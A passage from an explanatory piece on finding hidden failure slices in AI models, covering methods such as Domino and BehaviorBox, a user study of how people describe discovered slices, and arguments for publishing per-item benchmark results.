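Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find subgroups automatically. They grouped images by the network's internal activity and compared a group that had many errors with one that had few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. A radiologist comparing the two groups would probably have noticed this difference. But the method did not separate the subgroups in the X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands.

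Grouping images by the network's own activity may be one reason for such failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore details that don't matter for its task. If one of those details causes errors, the groups may not reveal it.

### Automatic slice discovery

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the task a formal definition in *Domino*. A model underperforms on a slice S if

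E[score | in S] < E[score | not in S] − ε,

where E is the average and ε is the smallest gap that matters. They used 10 percentage points in their tests on trained models. The museum's instruments clearly qualify, with 40% correct inside the slice and 94% outside it.

This condition alone is too easy to meet, since a collection of random errors also has a low average score. A useful slice must also be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept a person can understand, because people can't collect more training data for a set of unrelated mistakes.

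Domino uses a separate model that places images and text in the same vector space. It groups examples that have similar content and on which the tested model behaves similarly, then looks for the phrase closest to each group. Eyuboglu and colleagues evaluated it on 1,235 tests with known slices, such as a rare subgroup or one with many wrong training labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no bad slices.

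*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of Domino with ordinary breakdowns by age, sex and other recorded properties. In chest X-rays, the Domino version consistently found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups had about 90%. The ordinary breakdowns did not show such low scores. But the Domino version's chest X-ray groups did not align well with any recorded property, so it may be hard to tell what went wrong in them.

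Some of these low scores may also be a product of the method. In a set of skin images, it grouped 721 harmless lesions with 17 malignant ones, and the model had 5% accuracy on the group. The model must have called nearly all the harmless lesions malignant. The method groups images partly by the model's predictions, and malignant lesions are very rare in this set, so a group of "malignant" predictions will consist mostly of false alarms. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the lesions have anything in common besides the model's prediction.

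### Finding slices of text

Generated text is harder to mark right or wrong because many continuations can be good. According to *CASPER* (2026), an earlier slice method for text works only for classification with models that read text but don't generate it.

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compared two language models on the same text, so they didn't need correct answers. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each of about 80 million words. They combined these two numbers with 768 others representing the word and its context, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on the result. They kept a feature if, for the words that activated it most, the two models' probabilities typically differed by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Another language model then wrote a description of each kept feature's group of words.

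The average scores hid many of the differences. Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B had similar perplexities, 9.86 and 9.80, but differed on particular formats and sentence structures. Perplexity measures prediction error, and a value of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely words. Larger models were better at archaic spelling and dialect, which are relatively rare in training data. Models trained for chat had worse perplexity overall but did better on some kinds of dialogue.

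These groups are hypotheses that need further testing. Tjuatja and Neubig gave the two probabilities a large weight in the grouping, and they measured the differences on the same words. A group can therefore contain the examples of a construction on which the models differ and leave out those on which they agree. The descriptions also contained errors, so the researchers corrected some by hand and discarded groups that made no sense.

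A person can help with the search by confirming which errors belong together. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) call this active slice discovery in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it associates cold cities with the north. The software could then propose a similar question, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. GPT-5 wrongly answered "South", so a person would add this error to the slice. The software uses each judgement to choose the next example, often the one it is least certain about.

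They tested the method on online comments, using the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to recognise which comments belonged to a given slice. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of 12,504, or 2%. The paper's summary gives a range of 2–10% for several slices, but two of the four versions needed about 12% and 28% of the labels on the "disagree" slice. A few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians, which tend to share vocabulary, but "disagree" and "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000.

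How good an accuracy of 85.8% is also depends on the size of the slice. If a fifth of all comments belonged to it, a program that always answered "no" would score 80%. Because people had defined all the slices in advance, the experiment measured how easily software can learn to recognise a known slice. Finding an unknown one is probably harder.

### When people explain the wrong failure

A discovered group is useful only if someone can describe it correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students and a model that detected objects in photographs. They used Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, to produce 40 slices, and made 20 more by picking misclassified photographs at random. Each student looked at 12 slices, with 20 photographs in each, and wrote down where they thought the model underperformed.

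The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 points below the model's accuracy for that kind of object. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
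| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. More than a quarter of the descriptions from Domino and half of those from PlaneSpot would have led a developer to work on the wrong problem.

Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a slice were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. A description can fit the photographs and still be wrong because the methods look for errors. They might show 20 photographs of giraffes behind fences, nearly all misclassified, and leave out hundreds of similar ones that the model got right.

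People also often explained the same slice differently. Three students looked at each slice from the two methods, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25% of them. For 30%, they gave three different explanations. For one slice, all three noticed that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza.

The students did not know the model well, and a specialist might do better. The study used photographs, so the percentages may not apply to text. But the same selection effect could easily occur with text, and searching through many groups makes it worse. Suppose the museum's model made errors at random on 8% of all labels. Among 1,000 random groups of 20 labels, about four would still have an error rate of at least 30%, and software that searches for the worst group would find them.

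Developers can guard against this by searching for groups in one half of the test and measuring those groups' error rates in the other half. For text, they can also write new inputs that fit a group's description. If someone suspects that the museum's model fails on stringed instruments, 40 new entries about violins, harps and lutes would test the idea without reusing the errors that suggested it.

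### Publishing the result for every test item

Outsiders can do this kind of analysis only if they can see the individual results. Burnell and colleagues cite a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Someone with only the 90% figure could not have found this gap without rerunning the whole test.

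A 2023 paper recommended that researchers break results down by properties that might affect performance, design and annotate benchmarks to allow this, publish the result for every test item, and publish the annotated items. It cited an earlier analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results.

Current practice only partly follows these recommendations. Most of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* gave scores for subsets of the task, but breakdowns by type of error are less consistent. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found a table of failure categories in three papers, a partial account in four and none in five, though 12 papers are a very small sample.

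Researchers still rarely publish results for individual test items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that every benchmark run produces these results, but that researchers routinely discard them once they have the overall score. Exceptions include HELM, a large collection of language-model tests that has released item-level results for years. The paper also introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items.

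Basic information about how a test was run is often missing too. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Some developers may have published these settings in places the researchers did not search. Someone who wants to check a suspicious stratum needs both the settings and the results for individual items, but the study did not measure how often developers release item results.

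Developers of medical AI have a stronger incentive to test on subsets because, according to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, such testing is an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. No such requirement applies to most language models. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, advises evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and use their results.

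Developers have good reasons to withhold some material, because test items may contain private information and published items can leak into the training data of later models. But a developer can keep the text of a test private and still publish a file with one row per item, listing its strata, its error type and whether the model got it right. The museum's visitors could work out the 60% error rate for instruments from such a file without seeing any catalogue entries.
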